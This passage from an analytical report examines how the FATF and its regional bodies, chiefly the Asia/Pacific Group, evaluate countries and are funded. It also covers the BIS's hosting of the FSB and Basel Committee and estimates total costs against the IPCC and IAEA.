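The FATF's regional bodies cover areas such as the Caribbean, Latin America and West Africa. Officials from neighbouring states carry out the evaluations, under procedures based on the FATF's own. Each regional body is an associate member of the FATF, so its members' officials may attend FATF meetings and work on drafts. Only the FATF's own members make the final decisions, including which countries go on the grey list.

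### A secretariat with eight evaluations under way

The largest regional body is the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), whose 42 members range from China and the United States to Niue, a Pacific island with about 1,600 residents. An undated staff list in APG's *Role and Responsibilities of the Secretariat* shows 26 permanent posts, seven of them for mutual evaluations. The new round of evaluations is scheduled to cover every member except Afghanistan between 2026 and 2032, according to *參加 2025 年亞太防制洗錢組織年會（APG Annual Meeting）出國報告* by 蘇, 葉 and colleagues (2025), who attended the APG's August 2025 meeting for Taiwan.

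That makes 41 evaluations in seven years, or almost six a year. Each takes about 16 months from the state's deadline for describing its laws to the meeting that adopts the report, so about eight are under way at any time. The FATF's staff share the work on the 12 states that belong to both bodies. Even so, a full staff of seven would have little slack, and some posts were vacant in 2025.

Members agreed in principle to extend the round to 2033 and to ask the IMF and the World Bank to carry out some evaluations. They also approved a plan to take three to five secondees a year, but the secretariat first had to hire two more people to look after them. The secretariat had drawn up four possible budgets, the most ambitious of which would have made the APG a leader among the regional bodies. Members chose between the two cheapest and picked the one that paid for the two extra staff.

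The APG has also set each member a non-binding target for how many officials to lend. Taiwan's target is five assessors and three reviewers over the round, from a pool of 22 trained officials. Elsewhere, many people who took the assessors' course were unwilling to serve, so the secretariat is running fewer of these courses and a larger number of general ones on the standards. The Caribbean body, whose 24 members are mostly small islands, devoted a whole plenary in Barbados to training, according to Mondaq's *Cayman delegation participates in 61st CFATF Plenary in Barbados*.

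### Are the regional reports as good as the FATF's?

No published study seems to have compared the quality of the nine regional bodies' reports. In the last round, the FATF was concerned enough to give each body its own plan for finishing with "timely and accurate reports". In 2023–24, its secretariat and officials from across the network reviewed almost 15 draft regional evaluations and nearly 50 draft follow-up reports. According to APG's *Mutual evaluation reports*, regional reports go through the same network-wide review before publication as the FATF's own.

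Before that last check, members' delegates discuss the draft reports in the APG's evaluation committee. The APG's 2025 meeting considered reports on Niue and the Maldives. Its 2024 meeting, described in *參加 2024 年亞太防制洗錢組織年會（APG Annual Meeting）出國報告* (蘇, 林 and colleagues, 2024), considered reports on Timor-Leste, Papua New Guinea, Nauru and the Marshall Islands, among others. Across these six reports, the committee agreed to raise eight grades for Recommendations or outcomes and lowered none, although Canada, the United States and others suggested that some grades were too generous.

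Niue's grade for cooperating with foreign authorities was one of the eight. The assessors had proposed "moderate" because nobody had ever asked Niue for legal help in a money-laundering case, so its system was untested. Nine delegations wanted "substantial". Others warned that a higher grade without any cases to support it would make APG reports less comparable, but none formally objected. The FATF's secretariat then asked for changes to the text to fit the new grade.

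This looks like the leniency that Terman and Voeten found between friendly states at the UN. But the assessors may also have been too strict with countries very unlike their own, and governments ask for changes only when a grade seems too low. Neighbours' support did not always raise a grade. Ten delegations wanted to raise Timor-Leste's grade for international cooperation, but four did not, so it stayed the same.

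### Rules written for larger countries

Niue has one development bank (owned by the government), one money-transfer business, and one lawyer who works with companies and trusts. Five people run its customs service and two run its financial intelligence unit. Most residents bank in New Zealand, and the police have never investigated a case of money laundering. The assessors agreed that Niue's risks were among the lowest in the world. The main exception was the risk that somebody might use its register of foreign ships, run by a company in Singapore, to evade sanctions.

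The assessors still held Niue to the same standards as everyone else. They marked it down on understanding its risks partly because it lacked formal strategies and written procedures for sharing information. Niue's delegates replied that the heads of all its agencies work in one place and know each other. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering put the country under accelerated follow-up, so those few officials had to produce another report the next year.

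Niue did not write these rules, and a delegate from the Cook Islands told the meeting that parts of the method could not work there. States outside the FATF have some influence, however. According to NGM's *About the FATF*, a summary of the FATF's 2024–25 annual report, 146 jurisdictions attended that year's three plenaries in person. The regional bodies' executive secretaries now have a permanent guest seat on the FATF's steering group. When APG members found that the standards did not clearly define a casino, which mattered for Timor-Leste's gambling businesses, they agreed to raise the problem with the FATF, whose members decide whether to change the text.

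The grey list consists mostly of poorer countries outside the FATF. After South Africa and three others left it in October 2025, 20 jurisdictions remained, and none was an FATF member. The World Bank classified 15 of the 20 as low or lower-middle income, although only about a third of the world's economies are in those groups. Seven were on the UN's list of least developed countries. Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands were the only rich jurisdictions on the grey list.

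Poor countries may have weaker controls, so these figures don't prove that the FATF treats them unfairly. But a weak system matters less to the rest of the world when little money passes through it, and until recently the FATF's criteria gave too little weight to the amount of money involved.

Small states also fear losing their banks' accounts with foreign banks, known as correspondent banking relationships. The Pacific lost about 60% of these between 2011 and 2022, roughly twice the worldwide rate of decline. The grey list cannot explain most of this, because few Pacific states were on it in those years. The accounts earn so little that a foreign bank has reason to close them even if the FATF never lists the country. The standards contribute by making customer checks more expensive.

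Nauru's only banking provider was an agency of the Australian lender Bendigo Bank. When Bendigo decided to leave, Australia helped find a replacement under a treaty with Nauru, and the much larger Commonwealth Bank took over in 2025. Nauru kept access to banking because a richer government had a strategic interest in the island, and a poor country elsewhere could not count on such support.

### What the FATF has changed

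The FATF argues that its process brings poor countries help as well as pressure. After meeting donors and regional bodies in Strasbourg in June 2025, it said that evaluations and grey-listing "mobilise resources" for these countries. Some evidence supports this. The APG announced in its *Latest News* in June 2026 that it was working with Nepal to speed up the country's removal from the grey list. Mongolia, which spent a year on the list from October 2019, now has one of the top two legal grades on 39 of the 40 Recommendations. But a government under threat of listing will spend its aid on whatever its evaluators asked for, which may not be what its people need most. Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then the FATF's president, warned APG members in 2025 against letting their experts think only about passing the evaluation.

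In October 2024 the FATF changed how it chooses countries for the review that can lead to listing. A country with poor enough grades now gets priority if it is an FATF member, if it has a high income and more than two banks, or if its financial sector is larger than $10 billion. The FATF leaves out the least developed countries unless it agrees that one poses a significant risk, and it then gives that country two years to improve instead of one. The FATF expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round.

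Nobody will be able to check that forecast for some time. The regional bodies are adopting their first reports of the new round only around the end of 2026, and a country then gets at least a year to fix its problems. The APG adopted its first three in July 2026, all joint evaluations with the FATF, and APG (2026) reports no others. These three covered Canada, Malaysia and Singapore, so they don't show how a poor country will fare under the new criteria.

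In February 2025 the FATF also revised Recommendation 1 to encourage simpler checks on low-risk customers. A farmer who wants a basic account might then need fewer documents. This could bring more people into the banking system, but only if banks believe their own supervisors will accept the simpler checks. A foreign bank deciding whether to serve a Pacific island will still look mainly at its profits and what its home regulator expects.

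The FATF has started a project on what low-capacity countries need, and APG members want its permission to simplify the evaluations of three small members. Simpler evaluations would free assessors for countries where more money is at stake. Niue's case suggests that the FATF would lose little information, as long as someone still checked the ship register.

### Reaching non-members without grading them

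The FSB has a much lighter arrangement. Since 2011, its six regional consultative groups have brought its members together with authorities from about 70 jurisdictions outside the membership to discuss regional risks and comment on the FSB's plans. The groups do not grade participants or put them on a list. A small central bank can give its views for the cost of a few trips, but it has no obligation to act on what it hears, and the FSB does not check whether it does.

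The Basel standards spread without any such groups, and non-members adopt as much of them as they like. A 2018 survey of Basel rules in 100 jurisdictions by the BIS's Financial Stability Institute found that supervisors outside the committee tended to choose the simpler methods and leave out those that rely on banks' own models. This is sensible for a country with few supervisors, who would struggle to check a large bank's models.

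Governments can choose whether to adopt international standards, but they face some pressure to do so. Emily Jones of Oxford University and her colleagues found that governments in developing countries often adopted Basel banking rules to reassure investors and foreign supervisors, whether or not the rules suited their banks. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out and directed much of its banks' lending, largely ignored the newer Basel standards.

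The FATF has a better reason to insist on worldwide coverage than a body that sets bank capital rules. If Ethiopia sets weak capital rules, the losses fall mainly on Ethiopians, whereas a launderer can use one country's lax controls to hide the proceeds of crimes in many others. Voluntary adoption is probably enough when the harm stays mainly within the country that sets the rules, but when it spreads to others, the international body needs a way to find out what non-members actually do, and has to pay for it.

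### Who pays for the wider network?

The FATF's budget of €15 million covers only a small part of the cost of bringing the standards to these states. Members of the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG) pay fees under a formula that they are now reviewing, and the Australian Federal Police hosts its secretariat. New Zealand pays for a four-person unit that works only with Pacific islands. Canada has made a voluntary contribution to the secretariat, according to the APG. It also set aside C$3.98 million between March 2024 and March 2026 to help selected APG members improve their laws and supervision, according to the Government of Canada's *G7 Call to Action*.

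Much of the rest comes in kind. Malaysia's central bank supplied the rooms for a course on the standards in autumn 2026, and Malaysia, Mongolia, Pakistan, Taiwan and the IMF lent trainers to teach 44 people from 23 members (APG's *Latest News*). The state under evaluation contributes its officials' time, which is the scarcest resource on an island where one person may hold several government jobs.

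It is reasonable for richer governments to pay, since they wrote most of the rules and want other countries to follow them. But they fund the work for only a few years at a time, and the APG's secretariat has been asking donors how to find longer-term funding. New Zealand's current grant for the Pacific unit runs for five years from 2023. Unless renewed, it will end about four years before the APG is due to discuss its next reports on Nauru, Niue, Tonga and Tuvalu.

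## Who houses these bodies, and what does that do to their independence?

The BIS pays for nearly all of the FSB, so the FSB, unlike the APG's secretariat, doesn't have to look for its next grant. The BIS is the host organisation of both the FSB and the Basel Committee. A host is a larger body that houses a secretariat and supplies its employment contracts, offices or money. The FATF's host is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies that works on economic policy. A host lets a small body start quickly, but the small body comes to depend on an organisation with its own members and budget.

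### The FSB's accounts

In the year to March 2026, the FSB had expenses of CHF 15.2 million and an average of 38 staff, according to PwC's *Report of the auditor to the Plenary on the financial statements 2025/2026*. The BIS paid CHF 14.9 million of this, or 98%, and employed about 37 of the 38. The International Monetary Fund and Hong Kong's monetary authority supplied the rest.

The FSB never holds any of this money. The "contributions" are bills that others paid on its behalf. It has no assets, debts or income, so its accounts contain no balance sheet, and anyone who sued it and won could collect almost nothing. It also has no employees. Most of its staff come from member authorities, but they sign contracts with the BIS, on BIS terms and pay.

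Staff account for 91% of the FSB's expenses, or about CHF 350,000 per person, counting one or two graduate trainees. Part of this covers US tax. BIS employees pay no Swiss income tax on their salaries, but US citizens and green card holders still owe US tax, which the BIS refunds so that they don't take home less than their colleagues. These refunds cost the FSB CHF 1.6 million, although a fall in the estimated tax on pensions offset CHF 0.7 million. The remaining CHF 0.9 million is more than the FSB spent on staff travel.

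The total of CHF 15.2 million leaves out the offices and services that the BIS gives the FSB for free. The FATF pays for such things, so its budget gives a rough idea of their value. In 2024 it set aside about €34,000 per staff member for operating costs (including rent), OECD overheads and computing. At that rate, offices and services for the FSB's 38 staff would cost about €1.3 million a year. The actual value could well be higher, since the FSB also uses BIS meeting rooms.

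### The FATF's accounts

The FATF's members fund it, and the OECD charges it for overheads. According to the FATF's *Annual Report 2023-2024*, members' annual fees follow the OECD's method, which is based on the size of each country's economy. Voluntary contributions from some members for specific projects made up 34% of the budget. That would be about €4.9 million in 2024, equal to almost half of what the FATF budgeted for staff.

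*GAFI Reporte anual 2024-2025* (Gómez Muñoz, 2026) summarizes the FATF's next annual report for Mexican accountants. Its budget items for 2025 add up to €15.4 million.

| | FSB, year to March 2026 (audited expenses) | FATF, 2024 (budget) | FATF, 2025 (budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | CHF 15.2m | €14.3m | €15.4m |
| Staff | CHF 13.8m | €10.5m | €11.4m |
| Travel | CHF 0.6m | €1.0m | €1.1m |
| Overheads charged by the host | None | €0.9m | €1.0m |
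| People in the secretariat | 38 | 68 | 86 |

The FATF's secretariat grew by about a quarter between the two reports, while its staff budget rose by 9%. Some of the new staff may have arrived late in the year, or national agencies may have kept paying them. In 2024, 8 of the secretariat's 68 staff were secondees or on loan from their governments, and the FATF's budget has no line for the value of their work. The FSB's accounts do include the cost of people lent by other organisations, using an estimate where the actual cost is not available.

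An FSB post costs at least twice as much as a FATF post. Paris is cheaper than Basel, and the two secretariats may employ people of different seniority, but the host also affects the cost. The FSB uses the BIS's contracts and pay scale, and the BIS compares its salaries with those of similar institutions and markets. Free hosting can therefore still lead to high staff costs, although the BIS also pays most of the FSB's costs.

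Voluntary funding lets a government pay for a project it cares about, so rich members have some influence over what the FATF works on, even though each member has an equal voice in the plenary. Temporary grants also make it hard to offer staff long contracts. In April 2024 ministers promised to increase the FATF's core funding, and T. Raja Kumar, then its president, said this would give the professional staff job security.

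### The Basel Committee inside the BIS

The Basel Committee is more closely tied to its host than the FSB is. The BIS's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) lists it among the bank's own committees. The FSB, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors and the International Association of Deposit Insurers also have secretariats at the BIS, but they have separate legal identities and make their own decisions.

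According to the BIS's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025), however, the committee reports to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision, who approve its work programme and major decisions. It does not take instructions from the BIS's management.

The Basel Committee's place inside the BIS makes its cost hard to see. In its 2024/25 accounts, the BIS reports CHF 17.8 million of direct contributions to the three separate bodies, but its breakdown of administrative costs has no line for the Basel Committee and gives no number for the committee's staff. An outsider can work out what an FSB post costs, but not what a Basel Committee post costs.

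### What a host provides

A committee of officials from different countries has no legal personality of its own, so it cannot sign a lease or hire anybody. A host that has legal personality can do both on its behalf. The FSB worked this way for almost four years before it became an association under Swiss law in January 2013. In 2017 the G20's leaders welcomed the FATF's plan to explore becoming a legal person, but ministers did not take that step when they made its mandate open-ended in 2019.

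Borrowing a host's legal status also saves time, because a new treaty organisation usually has to wait for national parliaments to approve its treaty. The treaty that created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. The FSB's members first met in June 2009, two months after the G20's leaders announced it. They could meet so soon partly because its predecessor already had a secretariat at the BIS.

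The BIS can also pay more reliably than most governments, because it earns its income by banking for central banks and doesn't need a parliament to vote the money each year. Its contribution to the FSB in 2024/25 equalled about 1.5% of its net profit of almost CHF 1 billion, and that profit rose by a fifth the following year. The United States could stop paying the IPCC in 2025 and leave the panel short of money, but no single government could cut the FSB's funding in this way.

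A host's contracts may make staff more independent of their own governments. A Bank of England official who moves to the FSB on a BIS contract leaves the Bank of England's payroll, whereas a secondee's home employer still decides their pay and promotion. Only about 3% of the FSB's staff were secondees in the latest accounts, compared with 12% at the FATF in 2024. The protection is incomplete, though, since many officials on a host's contract will want to return to their old agencies.

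### What if the host withdraws?

The agreement between the BIS and the FSB runs for five years at a time and renews automatically unless one side gives at least a year's notice. The present term ends in January 2028. To end the agreement then, either side would have to give notice by late January 2027. Otherwise, it will continue until 2033.

If the BIS did end it, the FSB would have about a year to find new offices, new funding and new employers for its staff, with no reserves. The BIS has little reason to do this. Its owners include the central banks of every country in the FSB, and the FSB costs them very little. The BIS is also a member of the FSB.

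In October 2024 the BIS withdrew from mBridge, a cross-border payments system it had been developing with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Critics had warned that the system could help countries evade sanctions, but Agustín Carstens, then head of the BIS, denied that the withdrawal was political. The central banks continued the project without the BIS. The FSB would find it harder to continue without the BIS, because BIS employees do its daily work.

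A host is more likely to cut a body's funding than to evict it. The FSB's plenary approves the FSB's budget, but the BIS's board must also approve the bank's contribution. BIS general manager Pablo Hernández de Cos describes the bank's new strategy as consolidating its position after years of expansion, with "careful stewardship of resources". A host can also start charging for services it used to provide for free, as the World Meteorological Organization has done with some of the IPCC's administrative services.

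The FSB could reduce this risk by charging its members fees, as the other two associations at the BIS already do. In March 2025 the BIS legally employed 85 people who worked for the three bodies, 37 of them for the FSB and 48 for the other two. The FSB received about CHF 15 million of the CHF 17.8 million in direct contributions that year. The other two received less than CHF 3 million, so they must have covered most of their costs themselves.

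At their Cannes summit in November 2011, the G20's leaders called for the FSB to have legal personality and greater financial autonomy, while keeping its strong links with the BIS. The FSB got its legal personality, but more than fourteen years after the summit the BIS was still paying 98% of the FSB's expenses. Member fees would give the FSB more control over its money, but an unhappy government could then stop paying.

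### When the host has different members

The OECD hosts the FATF, but their memberships only partly overlap. In mid-2024, 11 of the FATF's 38 member countries and territories were outside the OECD, including China, India and Brazil. Another 11 countries, including Poland and Chile, belonged to the OECD but had no seat of their own at the FATF. Those 11 OECD members had a say in how the FATF's host was run, while China did not.

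So far this does not seem to have shut China out. A Chinese official, Xiangmin Liu, was president of the FATF in 2019–20, and another sat on the steering group that advised the president in 2024. People from any member country can apply for secretariat jobs, and the head of the secretariat answers to the FATF's plenary and president. The mismatch would matter more if the OECD raised its charges or changed its terms of employment, because FATF members outside the OECD could not vote on the change.

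The BIS has members in every FSB country and many others, but all are central banks or monetary authorities. National authorities other than Russia's hold 54 seats in the FSB's plenary, and 31 of these belong to finance ministries and regulators that are not central banks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, helps decide what the FSB does but has no share in the BIS, which funds the FSB.

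Being hosted by the BIS might lead the FSB to see the world as central bankers do. All five of its chairs have come from central banks, and the present one, Andrew Bailey, also sits on the BIS's board because he is governor of the Bank of England. But the FSB's members chose these chairs, and they might have chosen the same people with another host.

The staff are also less geographically varied than the membership. According to the FSB, 72% of its secretariat comes from Europe, although at most 10 of its 25 member jurisdictions are European, counting Russia and Turkey. The office's location in Basel may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, since only 52% of the people the BIS recruited that year were European.

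### Has a host swayed decisions?

A host's influence is clearest in who may attend meetings. When the BIS suspended the Russian central bank in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the suspension also kept the bank out of the Basel Committee. The FSB and the FATF, which have more separate identities, handled the matter themselves. Russian authorities agreed not to take part in FSB meetings, and the FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023. The BIS may not have overridden the Basel Committee's wishes, because many of the same central banks are represented in both. But a committee that belongs to its host has less room to make a different decision.

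Influence over the content of standards is harder to detect. In the early 2000s BIS economists, including Claudio Borio and William White, warned that banks and their supervisors underestimated risk during booms, and argued that banks should build up extra protection in good times. But the Basel Committee's second capital accord, published in 2004, included no such buffer. The committee added one in 2010, after the financial crisis, and advised regulators to decide when to use it partly by comparing the ratio of credit to GDP with its long-term trend, a measure BIS economists had developed.

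The BIS supplied an important idea but could not get the committee to adopt it until a crisis changed the members' minds. That looks more like persuasion than control. Hosting the committee still gives the BIS an advantage over other organisations with good ideas, because its economists work alongside the committee's secretariat and are available when members start looking for a solution.

The OECD's interests also overlap with the FATF's. The OECD leads much of the international work against tax evasion, and in 2012 the FATF added serious tax crimes to the offences that countries' money-laundering laws should cover. In November 2023 the two organisations published a joint report on how criminals misuse schemes that sell citizenship or residency. Neither case shows that the OECD imposed its priorities, since the finance ministries that send delegates to the FATF have their own interest in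 collecting taxes.

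## What do they cost once national work is counted?

Free offices and services from a host are only a small part of what the accounts of network bodies leave out. A fuller yearly cost has five parts:

$$C = B + H + S + E + P$$

$B$ is the secretariat's budget and $H$ is the value of the host's unpaid services. $S$ is the pay of secondees and other staff whom governments lend. $E$ is the time and travel of national experts and delegates, and $P$ is the time states spend preparing for reviews and answering them. Most of these bodies publish $B$, but anyone who wants the other four terms has to estimate them.

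The sum excludes what firms spend on obeying the rules, because any regime would impose that cost, whoever did the checking. That spending would also far exceed everything else in the sum. Ronald Pol puts the yearly cost of complying with money-laundering rules at $300 billion, well over 10,000 times the FATF's budget.

The estimates assume that an official costs a government between €2,000 and €3,500 a week, including pension and office, or €90,000 to €157,500 for a year of 45 working weeks. For simplicity, a Swiss franc is counted as a euro, and a euro as $1.15.

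### What unpaid authors contribute

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, has put a price on its experts' unpaid work. IPBES's *Financial and budgetary arrangements for the Platform* (2021) assumes that each expert gives 10% to 20% of their working time and would earn $52,000 a year, based on average academic salaries in 28 countries. IPBES had 533 experts in 2019 and 498 in 2020, so at 10% their time over the two years was worth:

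$$(533 + 498) \times \$52{,}000 \times 0.10 \approx \$5.4\text{ million}$$

At 20%, the experts' time was worth $10.7 million. IPBES received about $11.1 million in cash over the same two years, so their time was worth between half as much and nearly as much as the cash. Even the higher value may be too low, because the salary figure comes from a book published in 2012 and leaves out pensions and offices.

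IPCC authors seem to give similar amounts of time. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, told applicants that coordinating lead authors, who are in charge of a chapter, should expect 2.5 to 3 months' work over three years, plus four week-long meetings. That is about 10% of their working time. Authors' accounts suggest it can be much more. *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023) quotes Ko Barrett, then a vice-chair of the panel, as saying that her IPCC work was "two jobs in itself" in years when a report was due. It also cites an IPCC survey in which lack of time was the most common barrier to participating in the panel's work, named by 55% of respondents.

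The work of IPCC assessments is growing faster than the author teams. Connors, Pirani and colleagues (2023), in *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors’ Survey*, found that the climate literature grew more than fivefold between the fourth and sixth assessments and that review comments more than doubled. The number of Working Group I authors rose only from 165 to 234. Some of those authors dropped out and left their share to the others. Day and Meadows (2026), in *The Reality of IPCC Authors in the 6th Assessment Cycle*, also heard about time constraints when they interviewed authors from all three working groups.

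The seventh assessment has 664 authors. If each gives 10% of their time, valued at the IPBES salary, their work costs about €3 million a year. If each gives 20% and costs an employer €100,000 a year, the total is about €13 million. Travel adds about €2 million a year, assuming that 400 of them attend four meetings over three years without help from the trust fund, at the IPCC's standard €4,000 per journey. Government delegates and reviewers might add €1 million to €8 million, if 100 governments each give between a tenth and a half of one official's time.

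The IPCC's technical support units have 5 to 10 staff each, according to *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025). Four units would cost €2 million to €6 million a year, or €0.5 million to €1.5 million each. Japan sent nearly CHF 1 million for the inventories unit in 2024, which is around the middle of the range for one unit. The WMO and UNEP fund the IPCC secretariat's two top posts, which probably cost about €0.4 million a year, based on IPBES's valuation of one mid-level officer on loan from UNEP at $180,600 a year.

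Adding the CHF 6.9 million that the trust fund spent in 2025 brings the estimate to between €15 million and €37 million a year while the authors are writing, or two to five times the published cost. This leaves out the outside reviewers and the contributing authors, who write short passages on their specialties. Working Group I alone had 615 contributing authors in the sixth assessment. The estimate also leaves out the help that Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States give with running the panel's data centre. The IPCC lists this help without giving its value.

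Employers do not bear all of this. In IPCC Working Group II's *The realities of being an IPCC author*, two former authors describe doing the work outside office hours. But 81% of authors in the survey Tandon cites said IPCC work had raised their international reputation. This helps explain why the seventh assessment had far more nominees than places, so another body could not count on free labour unless its reports brought similar prestige.

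### Eight years on one set of banking standards

Officials negotiate banking standards as part of their regular jobs, so the cost is hidden in their agencies' budgets. The best description of this work is *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers the negotiation of the final Basel III standards between January 2011 and January 2019. Four American agencies took part: the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

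Each agency had a senior official on the Basel Committee and another on the group that managed the drafting. Working groups of specialists under these two bodies wrote the standards. The two bodies and the working groups all met at least once a quarter. The specialists also kept in touch between meetings, and the American ones briefed their superiors before each round. GAO examined nearly 600 internal documents these officials had produced, including briefing notes, talking points and analyses.

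The committee published 13 consultation papers, and the working groups read and summarised about 750 letters in reply. It also tested its proposals on data that banks supplied voluntarily. One test in 2015 showed that a draft standard method for market risk would require nearly nine times as much capital as banks' own models, so the committee adjusted the method. The Federal Reserve collected the American data, met the largest US banks five times in 2015 and 2016, and ran four more analyses of the whole package in 2018 and 2019. Negotiations over the output floor alone delayed the 2017 standards by a year.

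GAO names six main groups that developed the standards, and all four agencies took part in each group or its task forces, which makes 24 American seats. Some groups were temporary, so the low estimate is a quarter of one person's time per seat. The high estimate is one full-time person per seat, counting the analysts back home. On these assumptions, the four agencies would have put in 48 to 192 person-years over the eight years. At the higher salary, used here because American bank regulators are well paid, that work would have cost €8 million to €30 million, or about €1 million to €4 million a year.

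The committee has 41 other members. If they put in, on average, half as much as an American agency, the whole negotiation cost its members between €6 million and €23 million a year. This is a guess based on one country's participation, but even the low figure is substantial compared with the FSB's entire budget of CHF 15.2 million.

Some of this money bought influence. The American officials told GAO that they were mainly responsible for securing a workable alternative to credit ratings, which US law bars them from using, and the final standard includes one. A country that sends nobody to a working group saves the salary but has to accept rules that other countries designed to fit their own laws.

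### One mutual evaluation from start to finish

Reviews cost more than standards because the state under review has to work too. Australia's FATF evaluation runs over 2026–27, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The Australian Government's *Strengthening Australia's Anti-Money Laundering Framework* sets aside A$14.3 million (about €8 million) over four years from 2023–24, with A$8.6 million for AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency and regulator, and A$5.6 million for the Attorney-General's Department. The money comes from an account that holds assets confiscated from criminals.

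The A$14.3 million pays for legal reform as well as the evaluation, and Australia had a lot to reform. According to the Attorney-General's Department, it was one of only five jurisdictions, out of more than 200, that did not regulate businesses such as law firms and estate agents for money laundering. But the figure covers only new money for two agencies. AUSTRAC's *Portfolio Budget Statements* for 2026–27 describe the evaluation as a "whole-of-government" effort, so police, prosecutors and other regulators must be giving time that the figure leaves out.

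A bottom-up estimate excludes the cost of law reform. The table assumes the usual team of six assessors, plus three outside reviewers. The other numbers are guessed ranges, wide enough that they probably include the true figure for a medium-sized or large country. The table leaves out the FATF secretariat's work on the evaluation, which its budget already covers.

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
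|---|---|---|
| Assessors' time | 12 weeks each: €144,000 | 26 weeks each: €546,000 |
| Reviewers' time | 2 weeks each: €12,000 | 4 weeks each: €42,000 |
| Assessors' travel | €8,000 each: €48,000 | €15,000 each: €90,000 |
| The country's core team | 5 people for 2 years: €900,000 | 10 people for 3 years: €4,725,000 |
| Its other agencies | 20 agencies, 10 weeks each: €400,000 | 30 agencies, 25 weeks each: €2,625,000 |
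| Interpreters, translation and rooms | €50,000 | €300,000 |
| Three years of follow-up | Half of one person's time: €135,000 | 2 people: €945,000 |
| **Total** | **€1.7 million** | **€9.3 million** |

The country under evaluation bears about nine-tenths of the cost in both columns. It has the burden of proof, and it needs far more people to collect statistics, choose cases and contest drafts than the FATF sends.

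Lending assessors is cheap by comparison. The largest countries are expected to make at least nine loans over six years. At €24,000 to €91,000 of salary per loan, nine would cost between €0.2 million and €0.8 million. When officials are reluctant to serve, it is more likely because their agencies can't spare them than because their governments can't afford the cost.

The result depends mostly on the size of the core team. If the high estimate assumed a team of five instead of ten for the three years, the total would fall from €9.3 million to €6.9 million. A government might reasonably consider some of this work useful in itself, since it has to find out whether its prosecutors are winning cases anyway. But it would probably not do all of it, in the FATF's format and by the FATF's deadline, if no one were going to check it.

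### A year of evaluations

The FATF has 38 member countries to evaluate in six years, or about six a year. Their evaluations would cost between €10 million and €56 million a year. Members also send delegations to three plenaries a year and to the working groups that prepare them. If each of about 40 delegations needs one to four full-time officials, that adds between €4 million and €25 million a year. The table compares these results with those for the IPCC.

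| Yearly cost, € million | IPCC | FATF |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat's budget ($B$) | 7 | 15 |
| Host's unpaid services ($H$) | 0.4 | None (the FATF pays the OECD) |
| Secondees and other lent staff ($S$) | 2–6 | 1 |
| Experts and delegates ($E$) | 6–23 | 5–29 |
| Preparing for and answering reviews ($P$) | None | 9–52 |
| **Total** | **15–37** | **30–97** |

The FATF's members therefore spend between two and six times its official budget. The multiple is about the same for the IPCC, but nearly all of the cost outside its budget comes from writing and approving reports.

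Outside the FATF's membership, the regional bodies must carry out roughly 24 evaluations a year to cover everyone in seven years. Many of these countries pay their officials much less, and the entire government of an island like Niue could not supply the core team in the table. If officials there cost a quarter of the low rate, an evaluation costs about €0.6 million, including the assessors. At the full low rate, it costs €1.7 million. The evaluations therefore cost €15 million to €41 million a year in total. The nine regional secretariats might cost another €10 million to €20 million, assuming 10 to 20 staff each. Worldwide, the system then costs between €55 million and €158 million a year, excluding what banks spend on checking customers.

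### The same sum for the IAEA

The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, about 27 times the FATF's, but it also covers nuclear safety, cancer treatment, farming and much else. Safeguards take just under 40% of it, or about €160 million, and governments add roughly €25 million in voluntary contributions. This money pays for around 300 inspectors and for the analysts, technicians and laboratories that support them. In a typical recent year, the agency carried out about 3,000 inspections and other visits, which took some 14,000 days in the field.

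These figures also leave out national work. Each state with a safeguards agreement has to run an authority that keeps track of its nuclear material and reports to the IAEA. Officials from that authority often accompany IAEA inspectors. The European Commission has its own nuclear inspectors, and Brazil and Argentina run a joint inspection agency. National laboratories analyse some of the IAEA's samples, and several governments develop equipment for the IAEA or lend it experts. Nuclear plant operators also weigh material and stop work for stocktaking, but the sum excludes these costs to firms, as it does the costs to banks.

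If 70 states with nuclear facilities each employ 3 to 10 safeguards officials at the salaries used earlier, those officials cost €19 million to €110 million a year, and the total for safeguards rises to between €204 million and €295 million.

| Yearly cost, € million | In the bodies' own budgets | With national work, low | With national work, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF alone | 15 | 30 | 97 |
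| FATF and regional bodies | 25–35 | 55 | 158 |
| IAEA safeguards | 185 | 204 | 295 |

National work adds proportionally much less to the IAEA's cost, because the agency pays its own inspectors. The estimates all use the same salaries, so the ratios here compare low estimates with low and high with high. IAEA safeguards cost 12 times as much as the FATF on budgets alone, but about three to seven times as much when national work is counted. Because the IAEA works worldwide, it is fairer to compare it with the FATF and its regional bodies together, which lowers the ratio to about two to four.

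So a good part of the apparent saving is an accounting effect. A network body is still cheaper, but this seems to be mainly because it visits less often. The worldwide FATF system's thirty evaluations a year, each with six assessors on site for three weeks, make about 3,800 days in the field, little more than a quarter of the IAEA's total. Per day in the field, the FATF system costs between about €15,000 and €42,000, and IAEA safeguards cost between €15,000 and €21,000. The measure is crude, since FATF assessors do much of their work at their desks and part of the FATF's budget pays for writing standards. Still, it gives no sign that visits by borrowed officials are cheaper than visits by permanent inspectors.

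A network body that had to check its members every year would therefore lose much of its advantage. If the FATF gave all 38 of its member countries a full evaluation every year, the bill would be between €64 million and €352 million. Repeat evaluations would be cheaper, because a country could update last year's answers instead of starting again. Even at half the price, though, the high estimate would roughly equal the IAEA's regular budget for safeguards.

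## Who finds out when a state reports falsely?

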